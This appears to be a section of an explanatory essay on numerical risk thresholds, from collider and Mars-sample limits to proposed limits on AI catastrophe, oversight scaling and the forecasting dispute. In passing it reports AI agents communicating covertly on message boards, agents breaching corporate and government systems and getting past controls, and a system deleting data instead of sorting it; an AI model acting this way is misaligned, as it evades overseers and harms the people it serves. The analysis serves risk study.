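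### Kent's limits of 1 in 10^15 and 1 in 10^22

Kent looked for a limit in an existing rule, the policy of Britain's National Radiological Protection Board on burying solid nuclear waste. The board wanted operators to keep reducing the risk to the most exposed people until it was below 1 in a million a year. Kent assumed that a typical accident would kill about five people. If a yearly chance of 1 in a million is the most that society accepts for five deaths, and 6 billion deaths are worse at least in proportion, the limit for killing everyone is at most

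1/1,000,000 × 5/6,000,000,000 ≈ 1 in 10^15 a year

Kent's first limit counts only people who are already alive. For his second, he supposed that 10 billion people could live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, each for a century. Destroying the planet would then mean the loss of 10^17 lives, about 10 million times the present population, and the limit falls to 1 in 10^22 a year. He thought an acceptable risk should be well below each limit. He admitted that the second was controversial, partly because it is unclear who suffers the loss when people are never born.

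The weak point in Kent's argument is his starting rule, which limited the risk to each person. He turned this into a limit on deaths by choosing five victims. The exposed group could number a few hundred, and with 300 victims his limit would be sixty times looser. The board's ceiling for a disposal site was also 1 in 100,000 a year, although it set a separate limit of 1 in a million for rare natural events that could cause serious harm. Still, even if Kent's first limit were a thousand times too strict, the CERN group's main bound would be about 2,000 times the corrected limit.

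Kent accepted that his limits left out the benefits of research. A discovery at the collider might one day save many lives, and the chance of that need not be small compared with 1 in 10^15. He replied that although benefits can justify taking a risk, they cannot support the physicists' claim that the risk was negligible.

A second objection is that such strict limits would stop most human activity. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper about AI, considers the same objection to any rule under which a tiny probability matters if the claimed disaster is big enough. Kent thought the worry would be premature until someone named the activities his limits would stop. For the collider, he suggested that more theoretical work and a cautious series of trial experiments could have greatly lowered the bounds on the risk. He wanted society to debate and agree on limits before anyone proposed a particular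 experiment, and he wanted the debate to include experts with no stake in the outcome.

### Natural extinction as a benchmark

Officials at Brookhaven and CERN discussed a looser standard, the "asteroid test". An asteroid 10 kilometres wide hits the Earth about once in 100 million years and might kill everyone, so the yearly risk of extinction from such an impact is between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. Under the test, an artificial risk is acceptable if it is below about 1 in a billion a year. The CERN group's main bound, spread over ten years, is 1 in 500 million a year, which narrowly fails the test.

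Kent knew thoughtful people who found this reasonable, but he disagreed. An industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not excuse itself by saying that many more die of natural causes. Asteroids are also a poor example of an unavoidable risk, since scientists are working on ways to stop them.

Asteroids are only one natural danger. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimated how high the risk from all natural causes could be, including causes that nobody has identified. If the yearly risk is a constant *μ*, the chance of surviving for *t* years is

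e^(−*μt*)

They looked for values of *μ* so high that humanity would probably not have lasted as long as it has.

| Survival record | Yearly risk | Chance of surviving that long at this risk |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in a million |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 10 |

"An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" concludes that the annual risk of human extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and likely below 1 in 870,000. The second figure is less secure because, at that level of risk, the genus Homo would have had only a 1 in 10 chance of surviving as long as it has. It also relies on the record of the whole genus, in which Neanderthals and other species died out.

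The record might also understate the risk because only survivors can examine it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with several models of how long a species takes to develop science. In the simplest, the upper bounds on extinction risk from the 200,000-year record rose by less than a factor of two. If the risk had been very high, the few species to develop science would have done so unusually early, with a short history behind them. The record would be uninformative only if science always took a fixed and very long time to develop, which the researchers found implausible.

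A man-made extinction risk above 1 in 870,000 a year is therefore probably greater than all the natural risks combined. Because 1 in 870,000 is an upper bound, the natural risk could be far lower, and a man-made risk of 1 in a million a year could still be many times greater. The bound does not apply to the risk from nuclear or biological war, which our ancestors did not face.

The figure of 1 in 870,000 is close to HSE's annual one in a million only by coincidence. If the researchers had used a 1 in 100 chance of survival instead of 1 in 10, the figure for the genus would have been about 1 in 430,000. With 8 billion people alive, a 1 in 870,000 annual risk of everyone dying means about 9,200 expected deaths a year.

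### When the safety argument is wrong

All these limits assume that somebody can show that a risk is below them. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argued that for very small risks this is much harder than it looks, because a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. Then

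P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

A safety report gives only P(*X* | *A*), the risk if the argument is sound. Suppose that this is 1 in a billion, that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the risk is 1 in 1,000 if it is flawed. The total is

(1/1,000,000,000 × 999/1,000) + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1 in 1,000,000

The real risk is about a thousand times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so lowering the reported figure further would hardly change the real risk.

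The chance that an argument contains a flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2 per cent of drug administrations, although lives depend on it. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. An argument can also rest on a wrong theory or a wrong model. If theory, model and calculation each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 3 in 1,000.

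Ord and colleagues argue that when the calculated risk is almost zero, doubt about the argument nearly always raises the estimate, because the true risk can't be much lower but could be much higher. They suggest reducing this doubt by finding a second, independent argument. If each argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both were flawed would be 1 in a million, and in the example the risk from flawed arguments would drop to 1 in a billion. Brookhaven had two arguments, one based on theory and one on the Moon, but Kent pointed out that they were not independent, because the bounds from the Moon also relied on theoretical assumptions.

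The hardest number to defend in the example is the 1 in 1,000 risk if the argument is flawed. Retraction rates show how often arguments fail, but a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, and an error in the Moon calculation would not mean that strangelets exist. If the risk given a flawed argument were 1 in a million, the total would be only about 2 in a billion. The formula shows that a calculated risk can be misleadingly low, but it cannot give the true risk without a value for the risk if the argument is flawed.

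It is therefore almost impossible to show by argument that a risk meets Kent's limits. If a safety argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, a physicist can use it to show that a risk is below 1 in 10^15 only by knowing that the risk would be below 1 in 10^12 even if the argument failed. Kent seems to have seen this difficulty. In an earlier companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, he called even a 1 in a million probability of error "alarmingly high" for a global catastrophe.

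The same problem affects the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's later and more powerful machine. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that physicists had published no probability for a black-hole disaster there, though one, Michelangelo Mangano, had spoken of less than 1 in 10^40. A number that small can describe the risk only if the physics behind it is right.

### A limit on what escapes from Mars samples

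Space agencies planning to bring rock and dust back from Mars have a one-in-a-million limit on the chance of releasing Martian material on Earth. This limit does not require them to calculate the chance of a catastrophe. *2025 ESF MSR study* (Stoll, 2026) quotes the European Space Agency's current rule, which allows at most a 1-in-a-million chance that a single unsterilised particle at least 0.01 micrometres across escapes during the first 100 years after launch from Mars.

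The probability has stayed the same since the late 1990s, but the particle size has changed. The original limit covered particles of 0.2 micrometres or more, roughly the size of the smallest known free-living microbes. The European Science Foundation's *Mars Sample Return backward contamination* (2012) recommended lowering this to 0.01 micrometres to also cover anything like a virus, since the smallest virus then known was 0.017 micrometres across.

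A released particle would do serious damage only if it contained something alive that survived on Earth, multiplied, spread and then either caused disease or crowded out other species. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance of all this following a release, the limit would hold the risk of harm to 1 in a billion. But nobody knows whether Mars has life, so nobody can calculate that chance. The foundation's experts could say only that they believed it to be low. They described one in a million as a "reduction factor" on an unknown risk.

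They compared this with the Ulysses probe, which carried plutonium into space in 1990. Reviewers had calculated that an accidental release would add at most 1.5 in a million to anyone's lifetime cancer risk. They put the chance of such an accident at less than 1 in 100,000, which lowered the added risk to at most 1.5 in 100 billion. The reviewers could estimate both numbers for Ulysses, but a Mars mission has only a limit on the first step.

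The foundation reported that the official who specified one in a million for a Mars mission in 1999 wanted a level that the public and governments already accepted and that was strict enough to reveal design and cost problems. The foundation's experts surveyed how other regulators used the figure and found it "almost impossible to find a justification" for it, but recommended keeping it. They also mistook HSE's broadly acceptable level for the boundary between unacceptable and tolerable risk.

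Most of the rules in the survey protect one person at a time. The closest parallel to a limit on releasing Martian organisms is the standard for surgical instruments, which allows a 1 in a million chance that a live microbe, harmful or not, remains after sterilisation. American health officials called that choice "strictly arbitrary". The standard is a good precedent for limiting the probability of an event whose consequences nobody can predict, but not for the number itself, because an unsterile scalpel mainly endangers one patient, while a Martian organism that could spread might endanger everyone.

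Limiting releases has a practical advantage because engineers can estimate the chance of a leak from the spacecraft's design, though they could still make the kind of mistake that Ord and colleagues describe. The foundation warned that sensors are often not reliable enough to confirm that a one-in-a-million standard has been met. It also thought that the most likely cause of a release was human error or a deliberate act after the samples had reached a laboratory. The chance of either is harder to calculate than the strength of a seal.

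A 2025 review kept the requirement. Stoll's summary calls one in a million "a practical convention" and recommends studying public opinion, because recent pandemics may have changed which risks people accept. The reviewers also advised the agencies to immediately re-examine the probability limit and consider more sterilisation and containment if scientists confirm signs of life on Mars before the samples come back. Any release would then be more dangerous, so the same limit would allow a higher risk of harm.

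## Whether the threshold can be applied to AI catastrophe

Space agencies limit the chance that a particle from Mars will escape because nobody can calculate what harm would follow. Most AI developers set their limits at an even earlier stage. They list things that a system might be able to do, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and promise stronger safeguards once it can do them, but they give no probability of catastrophe. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wants a limit on that probability, and his figure is a hundred times stricter than HSE's one in a million a year.

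### Why developers limit capabilities rather than risk

A risk threshold limits how likely and how severe a harm may be, as HSE's figures do. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. Some laws use compute thresholds, based on how much computation was used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on the makers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

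*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds, because a model's capability is only one cause of harm. A model that could help to design a poison adds little risk if no poisoner can get access to it, so a limit on capability alone may be too strict. Capability thresholds for different dangers may also permit very different amounts of harm, whereas a company could use a risk threshold to hold expected deaths from cyberattacks and from biological weapons to the same number. Choosing a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk it estimates is acceptable.

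Koessler and colleagues' main argument against risk thresholds was that nobody could yet estimate the risks reliably. There had been few incidents to learn from, and researchers did not understand well why AI systems fail. The relevant information was also split between companies, which knew what their models could do, and governments, which had the intelligence about who might misuse them. A company that must show its risk is below a threshold also has a reason to produce a low estimate. They therefore recommended using risk thresholds mainly to help choose capability thresholds, and relying on the capability thresholds for most decisions until risk estimates improve.

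At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable". They could define these thresholds by capability, so the promise did not commit them to a probability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that developers still relied mostly on capability thresholds. Some used them to decide when to stop development or withhold a model, and others to decide when to strengthen safeguards. Developers often left out a safety margin for errors in their own tests.

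One developer sets its weapons threshold at an AI system that would let a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy" a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The threshold describes an ability, but not how many people would try to use it or how many would succeed, so a reader cannot work out what risk the developer is accepting. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave this developer a score of 7 per cent for setting a risk tolerance, and advised it to state its maximum acceptable risk as a probability and a severity.

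Regulators have not supplied the missing number. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to set criteria for accepting risks and include a safety margin. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers may express a risk as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution. One of the code's examples pairs a percentage range with a range of damage in euros, but uses X and Y in place of figures.

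In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper explained that certain laws on advanced AI define a critical incident or risk partly by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Unlike HSE's 50-death criterion, this definition covers only severity. As of October 2026, no government appears to have set a numerical limit on the probability of an AI catastrophe.

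### Marginal risk and a rising total

Developers increasingly assess "marginal risk", or how much a model raises a risk above a baseline. This makes sense for a danger such as cyberattacks, which happen anyway. But Ziosi and colleagues found that developers use different baselines, including human performance, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. If the baseline keeps moving, the total risk can rise without anyone noticing, a pattern they call a "boiling frog" dynamic.

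Suppose each new model is allowed to add up to 1 in a million a year to the risk from the models already in use. After 100 releases, the total could reach 1 in 10,000 a year, HSE's upper limit for the public, even if every release obeyed the rule. Koessler and colleagues also saw a danger if companies count the models they expect from competitors as part of the baseline. Each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

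They preferred marginal risk only where AI worsens an existing danger. Losing control of an AI system is a new danger, so there is no pre-AI risk to subtract, and a limit would have to cover the whole risk.

### Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million a year

In a statement for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), a comparison of AI companies' safety practices, Russell wrote that he was "looking for proof" that companies could reduce the annual risk of losing control of superhuman AI to 1 in 100 million. On 2 December 2025, he gave the same figure for human extinction in pre-trial testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman of OpenAI. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said that the risk people would accept as reasonable was "closer to 1 in 100 million per year".

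These are different limits, because people might lose control of an AI system and survive. If one loss of control in ten led to extinction, the limit in Russell's written statement would hold the risk of extinction to 1 in a billion a year.

He also gave two different reasons for the number. In the written statement he called it "in line with nuclear reactor requirements". But according to Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, he argued that people accept a one-in-a-million annual risk of a nuclear meltdown, which is a hundred times his number. In his testimony he compared the extinction risk to the background risk from asteroids. That comparison fits the number, but it is open to Adrian Kent's objection to the "asteroid test" for colliders, that natural deaths do not excuse man-made ones.

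Russell contrasted his limit with the risks of one in ten, one in five or one in three that he says AI companies admit to. Such figures usually don't specify a time period. A one-in-ten risk spread evenly over a decade would be about 1 in 95 a year, roughly a million times his limit. Most of the figures are also personal judgments. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind scientist, put the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or derail civilisation at roughly one in three. NDTV Profit's *Sounding the Alarm* (2026) reports that he called this an intuitive assessment, not the result of a formal model.

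Russell's proposal would require developers to show before release that the risk was below the limit. He testified that putting a reliable percentage on extinction risk is very difficult, partly because nobody understands how these systems work. A developer that could not estimate the risk would not be allowed to release the system, so for the most capable systems the limit would work as a ban until the science improved. Setting the limit at 1 in 100 million instead of 1 in a million would make little immediate difference.

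### Tegmark's "Compton constant" and formal guarantees

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), by the physicist Max Tegmark and his colleagues, uses the name "Compton constant" for the probability that a powerful AI system escapes human control. The name comes from Arthur Compton's wartime limit on the risk of igniting the atmosphere, which the paper gives as 3 in 100,000, ten times the figure that Pearl Buck published. The constant does not itself set a limit. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports that Tegmark wants companies to calculate it, and that his own calculation put the chance of a highly advanced AI posing a threat to humanity at 90 per cent.

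The paper studies oversight in stages, with a weaker but trusted system supervising a stronger one. If *p* is the chance of losing control in one such process, the process happens again after every interval *τ*, and any failure is permanent, then the chance of still having control after a time *t* is

(1 − *p*)^(*t*/*τ*)

If *p* is 1 in a million and the process happens monthly, there will be 1,200 chances to fail in a century, and the risk of losing control in that time is about 1 in 830. If *p* is 1 in 100, the chance of keeping control for even ten years is about 30 per cent. A limit on the risk from each new system therefore doesn't cap the total risk unless somebody also limits how often new systems arrive.

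Other researchers look for a mathematical guarantee. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a controller that makes an AI agent more cautious after each harmful action and less cautious after harmless ones, so that the long-run rate of harm settles at a chosen target. The guarantee assumes that a cautious enough setting would eventually prevent harmful actions. The controller also has to learn from observed harm, so it is unsuitable for a disaster that can happen only once. A bound calculated in advance from a model of the world doesn't require learning from disasters, but it holds only if the model is right. As with the collider reports, the chance that the model is wrong could be far larger than the calculated risk.

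### One in a million for eight billion people

If the chance of killing all 8 billion people is 1 in a million each year, the expected deaths are 8,000 a year and the chance of extinction within a century is 1 in 10,000. The table applies the same arithmetic to other limits, although only Russell proposed his for AI catastrophe.

| Limit | Chance of extinction in a year | Expected deaths a year | Chance in a century |
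|---|---|---|---|
| HSE's upper limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | about 1 in 100 |
| HSE's broadly acceptable level | 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| FDA's lifetime limit, spread over 70 years | 1 in 70 million | about 114 | 1 in 700,000 |
| Russell's limit | 1 in 100 million | 80 | 1 in a million |
| HSE's 50-death criterion, extended with slope −1 | 1 in 800 billion | 0.01 | 1 in 8 billion |
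| Dutch group-risk line | 1.6 in 10^23 | about 1 in 8 trillion | 1.6 in 10^21 |

HSE seldom asks for reductions below 1 in a million a year because they would usually cost more than they are worth. If a small chemical works exposed 500 neighbours to that risk, removing the risk would prevent 0.0005 expected deaths a year. At the £1 million per death that HSE used in 2001, this would be worth £500 a year. Removing the same risk to 8 billion people would be worth £8 billion a year. A safeguard against extinction could therefore cost a great deal and still be good value, so HSE's reason for seldom asking for further reductions does not apply to extinction risk.

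The limits for large accidents do take the number of deaths into account, but nobody designed them for a global catastrophe. Extending HSE's 50-death figure from Canvey Island to 8 billion deaths multiplies the number of victims by 160 million. The Dutch line was only a guide even for hazardous sites, and the best reason for its steep slope is the disruption to survivors' lives. Extinction would leave no survivors, so a slope that steep would need another reason, such as the loss of future generations.

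Regulators do not agree on limits for much smaller disasters either. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country. They found that most regulators seem to have copied limits from elsewhere, which may explain why so many use one in a million for individual risk. An AI regulator could also copy that figure, but there is no common limit on societal risk to copy.

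### A thousand systems at the limit

If a regulator applied the figure to one AI system at a time, as HSE and the FDA apply theirs to one source, and 1,000 systems each had an independent 1 in a million chance a year of causing extinction, the total risk would be

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000 ≈ 1 in 1,000 a year

Over a century, this comes to nearly 1 in 10. To hold the total to 1 in a million a year, the regulator would have to limit each system to about 1 in a billion.

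AI systems' failures are unlikely to be fully independent, since many developers use similar methods and could make the same mistake. This lowers the total risk. If all 1,000 systems, each with a 1 in a million risk, would fail in exactly the same circumstances, the total would also be 1 in a million. But this calculation assumes that each estimate already includes the effects of the other systems. In a 2026 incident at the AI company Hugging Face, agents used message boards to communicate covertly, according to Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*. Ziosi and colleagues found that most assessments test models in isolation, so they could miss a danger that arises only when systems work together.

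A regulator would also have to decide whether a "system" means a model, every copy of it or everything a company runs. American space regulators faced a simpler version of this problem with rocket launches. They originally applied a limit of 30 in a million each to debris, toxic gas and blast, but later replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together, which kept the overall level about the same. An AI regulator could likewise set one limit for a whole company or industry, but would then have to divide it among competitors.

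A threshold's strictness also depends on the period it covers. American aviation rules limit the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to 1 in a billion per flight-hour. For an aircraft that was in the air for all 8,760 hours of a year, that would be about 1 in 114,000 a year. This is nearly nine times looser than one in a million a year, although the hourly figure is a thousand times smaller. Koessler and colleagues thought that a 12-month period might suit AI companies' planning, but noted that it could miss a biological weapon that took several years to develop.

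### Future lives, consent and the cost of delay

Koessler and colleagues wanted any limit to account for the benefits people would lose if AI were held back. Shipping regulators have tried to do this by using airline revenues to estimate aviation's benefit per death it causes, then applying the same ratio to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI because it may leave out much of the value of a scientific discovery.

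The risk of extinction that someone would accept from AI depends heavily on whether they count future generations. Suppose that AI would lead to medicines that save a million lives a year, so that delaying it by a year would mean a million more deaths. For the 8 billion people now alive, a 1 in 8,000 chance of extinction also means a million expected deaths. Someone who counted only those people could therefore accept a risk of up to 1 in 8,000 to avoid the delay, which is 125 times the one-in-a-million threshold. If they instead used Kent's figure of 10^17 lives, which includes future generations, they could accept a risk of only 1 in 100 billion, which is 100,000 times lower than the threshold.

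Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who are sceptical of extinction forecasts, compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes even the smallest chance that God exists decisive. If future lives count for enough, extinction must be everyone's top priority however improbable it is. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, treats a risk as the hazard multiplied by what is exposed to it and how vulnerable that is. He objects that people who count every life until the sun burns out have a huge exposure but only a vague hazard, "AI". This is a fair objection, but someone who leaves out future lives can still find 8,000 expected deaths a year too many.

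Consent is harder to obtain for a risk of extinction than for a factory. A factory's neighbours can at least object to their own government or move away, but nobody can move away from this risk. At a summit in New Delhi, Russell accused governments of letting companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Fortune, 2026). He has also asked governments to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence (NDTV, *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*). Koessler and colleagues also consider regulators the most legitimate people to set the limits. But a national regulator answers only to its own public, and most of the people exposed to this risk live elsewhere.

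HSE bases its upper limits on a principle of equity, which partly addresses the problems of consent and delay. Such a limit would apply even if AI saved a million lives a year, but it would not settle how strict to be about risks below it.

### Whether anyone could verify the figure

Experience cannot show that a risk is this small. If a type of system runs for *n* years without a catastrophe, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident only that the yearly risk is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it is below 1 in a million would take 3 million years of operation, or 3,000 years with 1,000 identical systems, and developers replace their models far sooner.

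Nuclear engineers have the same problem and solve it by tracing a possible meltdown back to the failures that could cause it and estimating the probability of each one separately. Researchers have begun to adapt this method to AI. It is most promising for misuse, where an attack follows a known series of steps, and least promising for loss of control, for which Ziosi and colleagues note there are no relevant historical data.

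Koessler and colleagues suggested having a different assessor estimate each step, so that nobody could easily adjust the final answer. For a biological attack, the steps might be having the idea, acquiring the material, growing it, preparing it and releasing it. If each had a 1 in 16 chance of success, given success in the steps before it, the chance of completing all five would be about 1 in a million. But if every assessor had underestimated the chance by a factor of two, and it was really 1 in 8 at each step, the chance of completing all five would be about 1 in 33,000, which is 32 times higher.

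Some researchers want developers to write safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. A developer might use one to argue that the probability of catastrophe during the system's use is below a threshold. Engineers in other industries write safety cases for mature technologies whose failures they know well. Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. Tests that support a safety case may also miss abilities that a model would show with better tools or more computing time.

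It is easier to show that a system fails the limit than that it passes. Suppose that extinction requires people to build a very capable system, lose control of it and then fail to survive. An assessor with good reason to put the probability of each step above 1 in 100 would know that the three multiply to more than the limit of 1 in a million, but not by how much.

### The dispute over AI risk probabilities

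Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) argues that nobody has grounds for such numbers. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI to base an estimate on. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. The risk from AI depends on technical progress and on how people govern AI, and nobody has a comparable theory of either. Forecasters therefore have to rely on their own judgment, and their estimates vary widely.

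In a months-long tournament in late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and skilled general forecasters to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3 per cent among the AI experts and 0.38 per cent among the general forecasters. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the general forecasters gave almost zero. The participants tried to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

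A forecaster's good record on other questions does not show whether to trust their estimate here. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. Telling them apart by their results would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring method and about a trillion under another. Forecasters could therefore exaggerate tiny risks ten-thousandfold without anyone finding out. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that they do exaggerate, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to study its risks.

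This argument also applies to claims that the risk is low. A developer that announced a risk of 1 in a million would have no better record to support its number than a critic who said 1 in 10. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict AI, because governments should not limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Russell places the burden on developers, because they impose the risk on everyone else. Much of the dispute is about who bears this burden, which better forecasts would not settle.

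The two critics are less careful about uncertainty when they discuss policy. They write that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction. As a reader pointed out in a comment on the essay, this claim is uncertain too, and the critics have no more data for it than the forecasters have for theirs.

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) replied that governments have long regulated dangers they could not measure precisely, such as pandemics and climate change. He recommended "maximin", or choosing the policy whose worst outcome is the least bad. This rule doesn't require an exact probability, but Tokson applies it only where a technology poses a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe, so somebody still has to decide which risks are trivial. Maximin also gives no clear answer if, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, restrictions could lead to extinction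 too.

Tokson also thought that forecasters had more evidence than the critics claimed. They could estimate the chance of each step towards extinction and multiply the results. For loss of control, they could look at existing failures, such as a system that was trained to sort data quickly and learned to delete it instead. For extinction, they could look at species that died out after more capable ones arrived. These comparisons are a reason to take the danger seriously, but they are too loose to show whether the risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. He also relied on a survey in which, he wrote, most AI experts put the risk at 10 per cent or more, far above the 3 per cent median in the tournament.

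There is now more evidence about some of the steps. According to the Harvard Gazette, AI agents from four companies breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in the United States and Australia in 2026. Researchers can use such incidents to estimate how often agents get past the controls on them, but not how often a loss of control would kill everyone.

The sceptics at Breakthrough Journal would rather examine the particular ways AI could cause a disaster than argue about one overall probability. They expect most of these to closely resemble older dangers and to have readily available remedies. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Insurers could help estimate the cost of a large disaster, but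 not of extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

### What the individual limits already imply

Extinction would kill everyone, so nobody's yearly risk of death from AI can be lower than the yearly chance that AI causes extinction. A regulator who applied HSE's individual limits to AI would therefore also limit the risk of extinction. This is the best argument for using the existing figures. Its only premise is that people should have the same protection from an AI company as from a chemical plant. Someone can accept it without extending an F-N line, counting future generations or agreeing that deaths matter more when they happen together.

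Spread evenly over the years they cover, the estimates in the dispute compare with HSE's levels as follows.

| Estimate of extinction risk | Per year | Multiple of HSE's upper limit for the public | Multiple of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| General forecasters' median, 0.38 per cent by 2100 | about 1 in 20,000 | 0.5 | 50 |
| AI experts' median, 3 per cent by 2100 | about 1 in 2,500 | 4 | 400 |
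| One in ten, if over a decade | about 1 in 95 | 105 | 10,500 |

The general forecasters' median falls in HSE's tolerable region, and the AI experts' median is above the upper limit. For the real risk to be at the broadly acceptable level, the general forecasters' median would have to be about fifty times too high. That is possible, and the quarter of them who put the risk at almost zero may think so. But a developer who believes the risk is one in ten cannot consistently call it acceptable by the standards Britain applies to factories.

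Failing HSE's test would be a much stronger reason to reject a risk of AI catastrophe than passing it would be to accept one. At a risk of one in a million a year, each person would be as safe as HSE usually requires, but the expected number of deaths would still be 8,000 a year. People who want a stricter limit, as Russell does, can therefore agree that the risk should be no higher than one in a million and still argue that this is not low enough.

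A regulator could also make some decisions without knowing the total risk. Suppose a safeguard would remove a tenth of the risk. It would prevent 800 expected deaths a year if the risk were 1 in a million a year, and about 40,000 if it were 1 in 20,000. A regulator who thought the risk was at least 1 in a million could require any such safeguard that cost less than the value of preventing 800 deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour policies that make sense across a range of estimates, but they want those policies to be helpful even if the risk is negligible. That would exclude a safeguard whose only benefit was to make extinction less likely.
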